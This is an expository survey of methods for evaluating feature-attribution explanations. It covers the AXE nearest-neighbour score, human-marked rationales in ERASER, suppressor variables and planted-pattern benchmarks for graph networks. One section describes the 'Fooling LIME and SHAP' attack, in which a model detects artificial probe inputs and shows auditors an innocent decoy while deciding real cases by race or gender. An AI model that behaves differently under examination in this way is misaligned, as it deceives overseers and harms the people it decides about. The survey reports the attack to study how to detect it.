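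They proposed four metrics. Bias compares the average attribution of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels with sampled approximations of Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Completeness masks the pixels with the smallest attributions, up to 5% of the total, and measures how much the network's internal features change. Robustness covers half the image and checks whether the attributions in the other half stay the same. Mutual verification measures how closely two explainers agree.

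An explainer can score well on one metric and badly on another. LIME had the best completeness score on nine of ten networks and the worst robustness score on all ten. LIME first divides the image into patches, and Zhang and colleagues blame its poor robustness on this step because covering part of the image changes the patches.

The bias metric also reintroduces a ground truth. Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values, which they calculate by filling in missing pixels with an average colour, one of several conventions. DFKI, a German AI research centre, cautions on its website that checking one explainer against another may pass on shared biases. Zhang and colleagues argue that their metric doesn't favour Shapley-based methods. They point out that DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, had a higher bias than a method that doesn't, but this may be because DeepSHAP approximates them poorly.

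### Three principles

Rawal and colleagues want one score that needs neither an answer key nor artificial inputs. They set three conditions for it:

1. Local contextualization: the metric should not always prefer the same explanation for different records.
2. Model relativism: it should not always prefer the same explanation for different models.
3. On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the performer behaves on inputs unlike the real data. (The manifold is the region of feature combinations that real records occupy.)

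They argue that comparisons with a ground-truth explanation fail the first two. If the ground truth is a linear model's coefficients, it is the same for every record. Many common comparisons also use only the order or signs of the features, so an explanation gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

These faults come from using the same key for every record and comparing explanations coarsely, so not all answer keys have them. A key for a linear model can differ from record to record, for example by multiplying each coefficient by the distance between the record's value and the average. AXE is coarse in the same way because it uses attributions only to rank the features, so it would give the explanations (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) the same score for any given model.

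### Nearest neighbours on the named features

For each record $x_i$, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. It then finds the $k$ records closest to $x_i$ on those features alone, and uses the performer's predictions for them to guess its prediction for $x_i$. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the guess and $f$ for the performer, the score over $N$ records is

$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = f(x_i)\}$$

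AXE does not use the true labels. If the explanations for two applicants name different features, AXE uses different columns to find their neighbours. As printed, the algorithm looks for neighbours in the same dataset that it scores. The search must therefore exclude the record being explained, because otherwise, with $k = 1$, it could return that record and make almost any explanation look perfect.

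Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with a neural network that predicts diabetes. For one person whom the network classified as diabetic, four explainers gave conflicting attributions. With $n = 4$ and $k = 5$, they scored as follows:

| Explainer | AXE score |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.4 |
| LIME | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 |
| SHAP | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The scores presumably mean that the network had also classified two, three, four and five of the five neighbours as diabetic. If so, the scores for SHAP and integrated gradients differ by only one neighbour.

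The scores also don't resolve the explainers' disagreement about sign. SHAP counted the person's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. AXE ignores signs, so SHAP would still score 1.0 if all its signs were reversed.

### A biased model that behaves well under examination

The main evidence for AXE comes from models designed to fool explainers. Lakkaraju and Bastani had built misleading surrogates for an unaltered model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) instead altered the model itself so that standard versions of LIME and SHAP would produce misleading explanations.

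Many of the altered copies on which LIME and SHAP run the performer look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the copies from real records, then used it to switch between two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The biased model $f$ decides by race or gender alone, and the innocent-looking model $\psi$ uses only one or two decoy features. Real people get the biased decisions from $f$, while the explainers mostly receive outputs from $\psi$.

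Slack and colleagues tested the attack on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, crime data for American communities, and German credit applications. For the first two datasets, they invented decoy columns uncorrelated with race. For the third, they used an existing column as the decoy, the loan rate as a percentage of income. When the attack used one decoy, LIME ranked it first for every held-out record in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's weight went from 0 to 0.42.

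SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. With one decoy, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's explanations for 84% of COMPAS records, 85% of credit applications and all communities in the crime data. With two decoys, it succeeded for only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of communities. The models built to fool LIME agreed with the original biased model on every held-out record, but those built to fool SHAP agreed on only 91% for COMPAS, 80% for credit and 75% for crime, so the attack on SHAP changed some real decisions. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks.

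### AXE against two perturbation metrics

Rawal and colleagues recreated the attack in ten models across the three datasets. For each model, they handwrote explanations that each named one feature, which was either the protected one (race or gender), a decoy, or some other column. They scored these explanations with AXE and two perturbation metrics. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, measures how much the output changes when random noise alters the features an explanation ranks highest. PGU, the noise measure of Dai and colleagues, alters the lowest-ranked features instead, so a smaller change is better.

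| Dataset | AXE, protected feature | AXE, decoys | AXE, other features | PGI failures | PGU failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (2 models) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| COMPAS (4 models) | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.53 | 2 | 4 |
| Communities and crime (4 models) | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78–0.79 | 0 | 3 |

A metric fails a test if it does not score the protected feature above every decoy. AXE passed all ten tests, while PGI failed three and PGU failed seven. This criterion is lenient for PGI and PGU because it leaves out the other features. When those features are included, PGI puts the protected feature clearly first for only four models, and PGU for only two.

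PGI and PGU are vulnerable because they also run the attacked model on artificial inputs. If the model detects that an input is artificial, it switches from race to the decoy feature, so changing race no longer changes the output.

Rawal and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about metrics that reward attributions whose linear formula best predicts the model's outputs on copies of a record with random noise added. An explainer of LIME's type fits exactly such a formula, so its attribution would get the best possible score. With vanishingly small noise, the best attribution is the gradient, and a different way of making the copies gives SHAP. The metric would therefore favour whichever explainer makes copies the same way it does. The argument applies only loosely to PGI, which uses the ranking of the features and not the size of their attributions.

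The attack doesn't work against every test that uses artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and PGI passed seven of its ten tests.

Artificial inputs can make these scores unreliable even when the model isn't designed to deceive. Rawal and colleagues describe four clusters of points centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever the first coordinate is positive. At (2, 2), the second coordinate has no effect, and noise in the first changes the output only if it moves the point past zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that happens about three times in 100,000, so PGI is practically zero for both coordinates. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many of the noisy points then land in the empty space between clusters. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation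 Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this kind of distribution shift a major concern.

AXE needs only real points. The neighbours of (2, 2) on the first coordinate all have output 1, while its neighbours on the second are evenly split.

### The answer key behind the test

AXE needs no ground truth to score explanations, but the test of AXE on the attacked models does need it. Rawal and colleagues describe the ground truth in this test as unknown, yet they know that the models base their decisions on the protected feature. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) explicitly call the explanations that reveal this feature correct.

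Checking a metric on cases with known answers before using it on others is sensible, but the known cases have to include the same difficulties. These models are unusually easy for a metric based on prediction, because each relies on a single feature and, in two of the datasets, the decoys are uncorrelated with that feature.

Even so, the decoys scored well above the 0.5 or so that Rawal and colleagues expect from uninformative explanations. In the credit data, 69% of applicants are men, so always guessing the decision for men would score about 0.69, close to the decoy's score. A similar imbalance cannot explain the COMPAS result, because about 51% of those defendants are African-American. An uncorrelated decoy should therefore score near 0.5, as the other features do, but the decoys scored about 0.74. Rawal and colleagues do not explain why. If none of an auditor's explainers had named race,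 the decoys would have scored higher on AXE than the other columns, although the model used neither for its decisions on real defendants.

### Predictive features that the performer never reads

The lender's two matching columns are a harder case. The performer uses only the ownership column, but if an explanation names property tax instead, AXE selects neighbours with the same tax entry. Those neighbours all got the same decision, so the explanation scores 1.0, the same as the correct one. If the columns differ for 10% of applicants, the tax explanation still scores about 0.9 when $k$ is large.

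AXE cannot do better here because it uses only the original records and the performer's predictions for them. A second lender that approved taxpayers instead of owners would make the same predictions on those records, so AXE would give each explanation the same score for both lenders.

This exposes a conflict between the principles as Rawal and colleagues restate them in their follow-up on Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. Model relativism now requires the metric to favour different explanations when the internal mechanisms differ. On-manifold evaluation still requires it to ignore differences that appear only on unrealistic inputs. The two lenders' models have different mechanisms, but their predictions differ only for applicants who do not yet exist, so no metric can satisfy both principles. The follow-up also goes too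 far in claiming that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. AXE can show that a protected attribute predicts the decisions, but the model may be using another column instead.

An explainer could also score well without finding any predictive feature. Suppose half the predictions are positive, and the data include ten unrelated columns of random numbers. In each column, there is about an even chance that most of a record's five nearest neighbours share its prediction. An explainer that checks all ten columns and names one where this happens will succeed for about $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, of records. This is a form of encoding, and AXE does not prevent it, because it does not hide the performer's predictions from the explainer.

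### True to the model or true to the data

The purpose of an explanation determines whether crediting a feature the model doesn't use is a mistake. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI, to predict death within five years. Marginal Shapley values give BMI no credit, while conditional ones give it some because it is correlated with features the model does use.

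AXE is closer to the conditional approach. For a set of features $S$, the average prediction among a record's neighbours estimates

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{neighbours}} f(x_j) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Conditional Shapley values are calculated from the quantity on the right-hand side. AXE tests whether this quantity is enough to recover the prediction, so a feature can score well as a proxy for another.

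This test is the wrong one for a loan applicant who wants to change the outcome. The same paper trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal values than by conditional ones. But the comparison favours marginal values by construction. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature is reset.

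Conditional values did better in a biology experiment that used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values gave the dropped genes some of the credit and recovered more of the 40. This result also depended on knowing the relevant genes in advance, which was possible because the response was simulated.

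Crediting features that a model doesn't read can also help an auditor. If a model excludes race but relies on features correlated with it, conditional Shapley values may reveal this. A high AXE score for race is likewise a reason to investigate further. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value as a source of controversy.

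### Rebuilding predictions from the whole explanation

AXE does not yet seem to have drawn an independent reply. But Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, develop a related test that uses the size and sign of every attribution. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, $c_j$, which gives the feature's contribution at each of its values, and add the curves up:

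$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

Only the constant $\alpha_0$ is fitted. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the performer's predictions that $g$ reproduces on new records. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each curve, SHAP's average score fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average.

They warn against a simpler nearest-neighbour test for SHAP, which would predict the model's output for a new record from the summed attributions of nearby records. Because SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average, the test would just average the neighbours' predictions, and invented attributions with the same totals would score equally well. AXE avoids this problem because it uses the features an explanation names to choose the neighbours.

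A method can also get much of the score in Selbæk and Hammer's own test without using explanations. As a control, they made a curve for each feature by averaging the performer's predictions over records with similar values of that feature. With a fitted weight for each curve, the control reached an $R^2$ of 0.781, against 0.823 for SHAP.

Their results also weaken the general case against perturbation metrics. They damaged explanations by known amounts and checked how often each metric scored the intact version higher. Their metric did so 96.7% of the time, and faithfulness correlation, an older metric that replaces features with their average values, did so 98.0% of the time. The difference is too small to show that either metric is better. The tests used ordinary models, not ones designed to recognize artificial inputs.

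The ranking of explainers depended on whether the features were related. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction as one feature varies. SHAP beat them by 0.096 on 13 real datasets but did slightly worse on each of five synthetic datasets with independent features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model.

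When features are dependent, like the lender's two columns, a good score still doesn't show which of them the model uses. Selbæk and Hammer also compared marginal and conditional versions of SHAP for models made of decision trees. The two versions' average scores on the real datasets differed by only 0.0004.

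## Answer keys taken from the task: human-marked evidence and planted features

Scores based on how well an explanation predicts the model's output can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with it. An answer key might, and answer keys usually come from the task. Either people mark the evidence for the right answer, or researchers generate the data themselves with planted features.

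### Evidence marked by people

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, checking a claim against source texts, and deciding from the full report of a medical trial whether a treatment raised or lowered some outcome. The original annotators had not always marked everything relevant, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for some of the documents, using medical doctors for the trial reports.

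Annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six collections where it was measured. Some of that agreement comes from the instructions. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For "neither", annotators were allowed to highlight words only in the second sentence. An explainer would therefore lose marks for highlighting the first sentence, even if it correctly showed that the model had compared the two.

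DeYoung and colleagues score an explanation that selects words by dividing the number of words that both the annotator and the explainer chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If the annotator marks 8 words, the explainer marks 10 and they share 6, the result is 6/12, or 0.5. Only values above 0.5 count as a match, so this explanation narrowly fails. They also calculate a word-level F1, which is 0.67 here (precision 0.6, recall 0.75). For explainers that give every word a score, they use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the annotator's words rank above the others.

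The table compares these AUPRC scores with a perturbation measure, the average drop in predicted probability when the top-ranked words are deleted. Attention here means the weights the performer uses to combine the words of a text.

| Collection | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random ranking | Fall in probability: attention | Fall in probability: LIME | Fall in probability: random ranking |
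|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the trial reports, attention picked out much of what the doctors had marked, but deleting those words made no difference to the model's predictions. The model was poor, with an F1 of 0.43, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that the deletion test hardly distinguishes explainers when the model is weak. On the film reviews, where the model was very good (0.97), attention again agreed better with people, while LIME found words that affected the predictions more. LIME's words had more effect than attention's on all seven collections, but attention agreed better with the human markings on five.

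Agreement with human marks can also change a lot while accuracy barely moves. DeYoung and colleagues trained models that select words and then predict from those alone. On e-SNLI, training the selector on human marks raised its word-level F1 from 0.38 to 0.69, but raised the model's predictive score only from 0.903 to 0.917.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Suppose that nearly all the positive reviews in a training set come from one magazine, and a classifier learns to rely on the magazine's name in the byline. It correctly labels a new review from that magazine as positive. An annotator has marked "superb acting and a gripping plot" as the evidence for that label. One explainer highlights the magazine's name, and another highlights the marked phrase. Changing the name would reverse the prediction, while deleting the phrase would leave it unchanged, so the first explainer correctly identifies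 what the classifier used. Yet when scored against the annotation, the first explainer gets an F1 of 0 and the second gets 1.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg don't want tests of faithfulness to use human marks. Asking people to judge the explanations directly has the same weakness, because they would find an explanation that points to the praise more convincing than one that points to the byline.

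An explainer can even get a high score without access to the model it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems that learn to write explanations from examples written by people. These systems produce convincing text, but their training doesn't tie it to what the model did. An explainer trained on the highlights in ERASER could likewise learn where people find evidence, and would then give the same explanation for a careful classifier and for one that relies on bylines.

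DeYoung and colleagues accept the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. They report agreement with human-marked evidence as a measure of plausibility, score faithfulness separately, and do not treat any one metric as decisive.

### Training the performer to need the marked words

The strongest reply is to change the performer so that the human marks become true of it. Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Explain: Generating Stable Explanations Fast*, tried this with film reviews. (The paper shares its main title with the one that introduced L2X but comes from a different group.) They made a copy of each review with the marked words masked, labelled the copy "neutral", and trained a classifier on both versions. With $x$ for the review, $r$ for the marked words and $y$ for the sentiment, training maximizes

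$$\sum_{(x,r,y)} \Big[\log \Pr\big(f(x)=y\big) + \log \Pr\big(f(x-r)=\text{neutral}\big)\Big]$$

If training succeeds, the classifier no longer gives its verdict when the marked words are masked. An explanation that leaves out all of those words has then missed something the verdict depends on. The byline classifier would fail this training because the magazine's name remains in the masked copy.

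Situ and colleagues used the marked words to score six explanation methods, along with small networks they had trained to imitate each method. The F1 scores were low, between 2% and 21%. The highest recall, 92% on positive reviews, came with a precision of 10%, so that explainer highlighted roughly nine times as many words as the annotators had marked. Situ and colleagues had expected precision to be lower than recall, because the annotators had not marked every relevant word and the classifier could also use the unmarked ones.

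The training makes the marked words necessary for the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the whole explanation. A classifier could use the marked words only to detect that the text expresses an opinion, and use unmarked words to tell whether that opinion is positive or negative. This classifier would satisfy both terms of the objective, but an explainer that correctly highlighted the unmarked words would lose precision.

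If masking leaves a visible marker, only the neutral copies contain it. The classifier can then learn to answer "neutral" whenever it sees the marker, much as the retrained models in the remove-and-retrain test can learn from the blanks. It can still use bylines to classify complete reviews. One way to prevent this is to add copies that have random unmarked words masked but keep the original label.

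The classifier was right on 83.8% of the training set but only 74.5% of the test set, so the training did not fully carry over to new reviews. Even if it had, the marks would describe only this specially trained classifier, and anyone who wanted to explain an existing model would have to replace it first. The method produces a partly reliable key for reviews where masking the marked words removes the verdict and masking the same number of other words doesn't, but the evidence for that key comes from testing the model rather than from the annotators.

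### A feature that helps without being informative

Researchers who generate their own data know exactly which inputs carry the signal, so they avoid the vagueness of human highlights. But an answer key based on the data can still contradict one based on the model.

Let $z$ be the quantity to predict and $d$ some unrelated noise. The two inputs are

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. It needs $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$, but $x_2$ by itself contains no information about $z$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Stefan Haufe and colleagues used such examples in 2014 to show that a linear model's weights are easy to misread.

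Suppose $z$ and $d$ are fair coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1. Then $x_1$ is 2, 0 or −2. A value of 2 or −2 determines $z$, but half the time $x_1$ is 0, and $z$ is then equally likely to be 1 or −1.

| Input | Information about $z$ on its own | Information it adds when the other input is known | Weight in the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | −1 |

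Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that definition, the key contains only $x_1$. A key based on the model contains both inputs, because both have nonzero weights. No explainer can satisfy both keys, since giving $x_2$ any credit is a mistake under the first key but required by the second.

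The lender's two matching columns are the reverse case, since each is informative alone but adds nothing once the other is known. Suppressors also make prediction-based tests fail in a new way. The model's output here is $z$, which is independent of $x_2$, so predictions are evenly split among records with similar values of $x_2$. AXE, the nearest-neighbour score of Rawal and colleagues, would therefore rate an explanation that names $x_2$ at chance level, although every prediction depends on $x_2$.

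Wilming and colleagues defend their definition with a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. But a patient who asks whether the model used their sex should be told that it did.

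The definition wrongly excludes features that predict the label only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when two coin tosses differ and 0 when they match. Neither toss alone is associated with the label, so the definition would exclude both, although together they determine it.

### Which explainers credit the suppressor

The model's average output is 0, and its output is 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$. For this input, marginal SHAP assigns all of the credit to $x_2$, while conditional SHAP assigns ½ to each feature.

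Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out formulas for a more general version with normally distributed noise. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would keep the suppressor. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, both versions of SHAP, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations all credit the suppressor. So do two tests that measure how much the model's performance drops when a feature is removed or shuffled. The researchers conclude that such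 tests can't substitute for correctness, but this follows only if correctness is defined by the data, as they define it. Someone who wants to know what the model uses would count the same result in the tests' favour.

The methods that give the suppressor zero all use statistics of the training data. The simplest, the linear activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues, multiplies the model's weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the coin example, this gives

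$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the covariance of each input with the model's output, and $x_2$ gets zero because it does not vary with that output.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already tested this on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal occupies patches in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, occupies the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier can therefore use the upper right patch to subtract the distractor from the mixture in the upper left. The key contains only pixels that carry the signal, so any credit given to the right half of the image counts as an error.

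When the signal was strong, the linear classifiers were almost always correct. Each explainer's score measured how well it ranked the signal pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle features levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction score back through the network, did moderately well. Four methods that use the statistics of the training data approached 1. Some of the others, including LRP, gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which holds only signal, than to the upper right, which holds only the distractor.

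The top methods' success is weaker evidence that they explain models than their scores suggest. Two of them produce explanations for individual images, but Wilming and colleagues note that these explanations closely match the average over all images and barely resemble the image being explained. In data of this kind, the covariance between each pixel and the true label would identify the same pixels, so a calculation that never uses the model could score highest.

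*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), by the same group, argues from the results that researchers should define what an explanation is for before designing methods to produce one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the correction to non-linear models. Its method fits a local linear surrogate, as LIME does, then converts the surrogate's weights into a pattern that assigns less importance to suppressors.

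The 2023 paper acknowledges that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. If $x_2$ contains a trace of the signal, its correct importance is no longer zero, and the definition doesn't specify what it should be.

Other planted keys specify how much each feature matters as well as where it is. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) compares 13 explainers on images of simple shapes on textured backgrounds, with labels calculated from the shapes. Methods that pass the output back through the network came closer to the key than LIME, SHAP and other methods that cover parts of the image, but produced noisier maps. The paper treats closeness to the key as fidelity to the model, but the key describes how the researchers calculated the labels, so closeness measures fidelity only if the network learned the same calculation.

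### Graph networks that ignore the planted pattern

Whether the network had learned the planted feature became a particular concern with graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then classifies a node or the whole graph. In a typical benchmark, researchers attach a small pattern, such as a grid or the outline of a house, to random graphs and let the pattern determine the label. They train a network to high accuracy, run an explainer, and check whether it highlights the pattern.

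Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that a network can be accurate without using the pattern, and then no faithful explainer will find it. They describe five pitfalls:

- The network has a default class. It answers "house" unless it finds a grid, so it never looks for houses.
- The evidence is redundant. More than one feature gives away the label, and the network uses one that the key omits.
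- A trivial explanation fits the key. A rule that never consults the network, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, gets a good score.
- The network is too weak. It has not learned the task well enough to use the pattern.
- The architecture does not suit the key. The network has to process nodes outside the pattern, so an explainer cannot isolate the pattern.

A network can predict one class by default, whenever it finds no evidence for the other. This is easy to overlook because the network can still have perfect accuracy. If every graph contains either a house or a grid, a network that only detects grids is never wrong, and removing the house from a graph doesn't change its prediction. Yet an explainer gets full marks for highlighting the house and none for reporting that the house plays no part. Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* makes the same point about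 redundant evidence, where the answer key may record one valid rationale while the network relies on another.

*GraphFramEx* (2022) gives direct evidence that trivial explanations can succeed. It tested personalized PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps returning to the node in question. This ranking depends only on the graph, not on the network being explained, yet it did best on the synthetic benchmarks. Gradient methods did better on tasks with more complex graphs.

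The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* contains three replacement benchmarks: infection, community and saturation. In the infection task, the network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one, so it has to follow a particular path. In the community task, the evidence is spread over a group of closely linked nodes. The saturation task includes evidence against a class, as well as cases with so much evidence that a small change to the input no longer affects the output. These designs make it harder for a network to succeed without the intended evidence, but the answer key still comes from the task.

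The older benchmarks can be reliable. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) checked whether the network's prediction changes when the explanation is removed and stays the same when only the explanation is kept. On three datasets with planted or known patterns, the resulting ranking of explainers was highly correlated with the ranking by agreement with the answer key. We would expect this if the networks had learned those patterns, but the two rankings could differ for a network that has learned something else.

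*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the term "plausibility" for agreement with the planted pattern and reports it separately from fidelity to the network. That is a better name, even though no one marked the evidence by hand.

More recent work has tried to find keys in real molecules. In *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) do this with a colouring procedure. Each atom starts with a colour for its element, and in each round it gets a new colour based on its neighbours' colours. After three rounds, the colour summarizes the atom's surroundings up to three bonds away. A standard graph network with three layers cannot distinguish surroundings that have the same colour. Fontanesi and colleagues look for colours that separate the classes within some subset of the molecules, and use the corresponding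 pieces of molecule as the key. They released 15 datasets and the code to generate more than 2,000 others.

This largely solves the problem of unsuitable architectures, because the key contains only patterns that the network can detect. But a network that can detect a pattern may still not use it, and may instead treat that class as the default or rely on another piece that occurs in the same molecules. Fontanesi and colleagues therefore call their keys proxies. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) also uses real molecules, with labels whose reasons are known, and reports that existing graph explainers have clear limitations. As with the synthetic graphs, a low score could be due to the explainer or the network.

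### Known shortcuts and evidence that people can check

A planted feature is most informative as an answer key when researchers confirm that the model uses it. Suppose they add a watermark to every picture of a horse and to no others. If the trained classifier does much worse without the watermarks, it was relying on them. An explainer that fails to highlight the watermark has then missed a known shortcut, which is a serious failure for a tool meant to find unknown ones.

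Success is harder to interpret, because an explainer might highlight any watermark, even one that appears equally often on all classes and so carries no information about the label. The classifier may still process such a watermark to subtract its effect, as $x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the noise. Removing the watermark from new pictures need not hurt this classifier, just as $x_1 - x_2$ still gives the right answer when $d$ is always zero. The two classifiers call for different responses because only the first has learned a shortcut, but their heat maps can look the same.

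*Feature salience* (2026), also from Haufe's group, finds that explanations depend more on how strongly a feature stands out than on how informative it is for the task. A test for shortcuts therefore needs a second classifier, trained on pictures where the watermark is uninformative. An explainer passes only if it gives the watermark clearly more importance for the classifier that depends on it than for the second one.

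The paper also warns that crediting suppressors leads to false discoveries and to advice that cannot work. The warning is right for a scientist looking for causes of a disease, or a patient who wants to avoid it, because changing a suppressor does not change the outcome. It applies less clearly to an applicant who only wants a different decision. If a lender's model computes $x_1 - x_2$, lowering $x_2$ raises the score, whether or not it makes the applicant more likely to repay.

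Agreement with human marks is also worth measuring when readers want to check an answer. The trial reports in ERASER average 4,761 tokens (words or parts of words), and few readers will read a whole report to check one conclusion. DeYoung and colleagues' best system for this task selects sentences and then predicts from them. Its word-level F1 against the doctors' marks was 0.47, compared with 0.12 for an older system of the same kind. A doctor who reads the right sentences can see whether the trial supports the conclusion, even if another model reached that conclusion from different sentences.

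## Models whose correct attributions are known

Human annotations and planted features describe the task, but a model may solve the task in some other way. Researchers can get a stricter ground truth from a model so simple that they can work out each input's contribution from its formula. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) calls this a white-box check. It tests whether explainers that describe a prediction as a sum of contributions can explain models that really are sums.

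### Additive performers

Each performer adds up a number of terms, and each term depends on one or more features:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of features in term $j$, and $C_j$ is the term's value for the given record. The answer key is the list of terms with their values. For $F(x) = x_1^2 + 3x_2 + x_3x_4$ and the record (2, 1, 1, 5), the key is 4 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$, and 5 for $x_3$ and $x_4$ jointly. The 5 is not split between $x_3$ and $x_4$ because they interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other.

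Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. They also trained additive models on real data: Boston house prices, the COMPAS records, home-equity credit applications from FICO, and shrunken images of four handwritten digits. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit smooth curves to the features, and others were neural networks in which a separate small network computes each term. In the network for digits, each filter covers only two pixels, so no term involves more than two.

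The five explainers tested were LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots (PDP), MAPLE and SHAPR. MAPLE uses a random forest to find similar records and fits a linear formula to them. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features.

### Matching the terms

All five explainers give one number per feature, while the key may have one number for a pair. To compare them, an algorithm called MatchEffects links every true term to every explained term that shares a feature with it. It then groups all terms that are linked directly or indirectly and compares the true and explained totals within each group. In the example, an explainer that gives 2 to $x_3$ and 3 to $x_4$ gets full marks for that group, and so does one that gives 0 and 5.

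This would let an explainer score well by putting all the features into a single term, since only the total would then have to be right. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how much the explained terms overlap with the true ones. For the digits, the overlap is 0.5 because each true term has two pixels and each explained term has one.

The explainers also use different units. LIME and MAPLE produce coefficients, so Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each one by its feature's value to get a contribution. SHAP and SHAPR measure contributions relative to an average, so the researchers add back the average of the true contribution.

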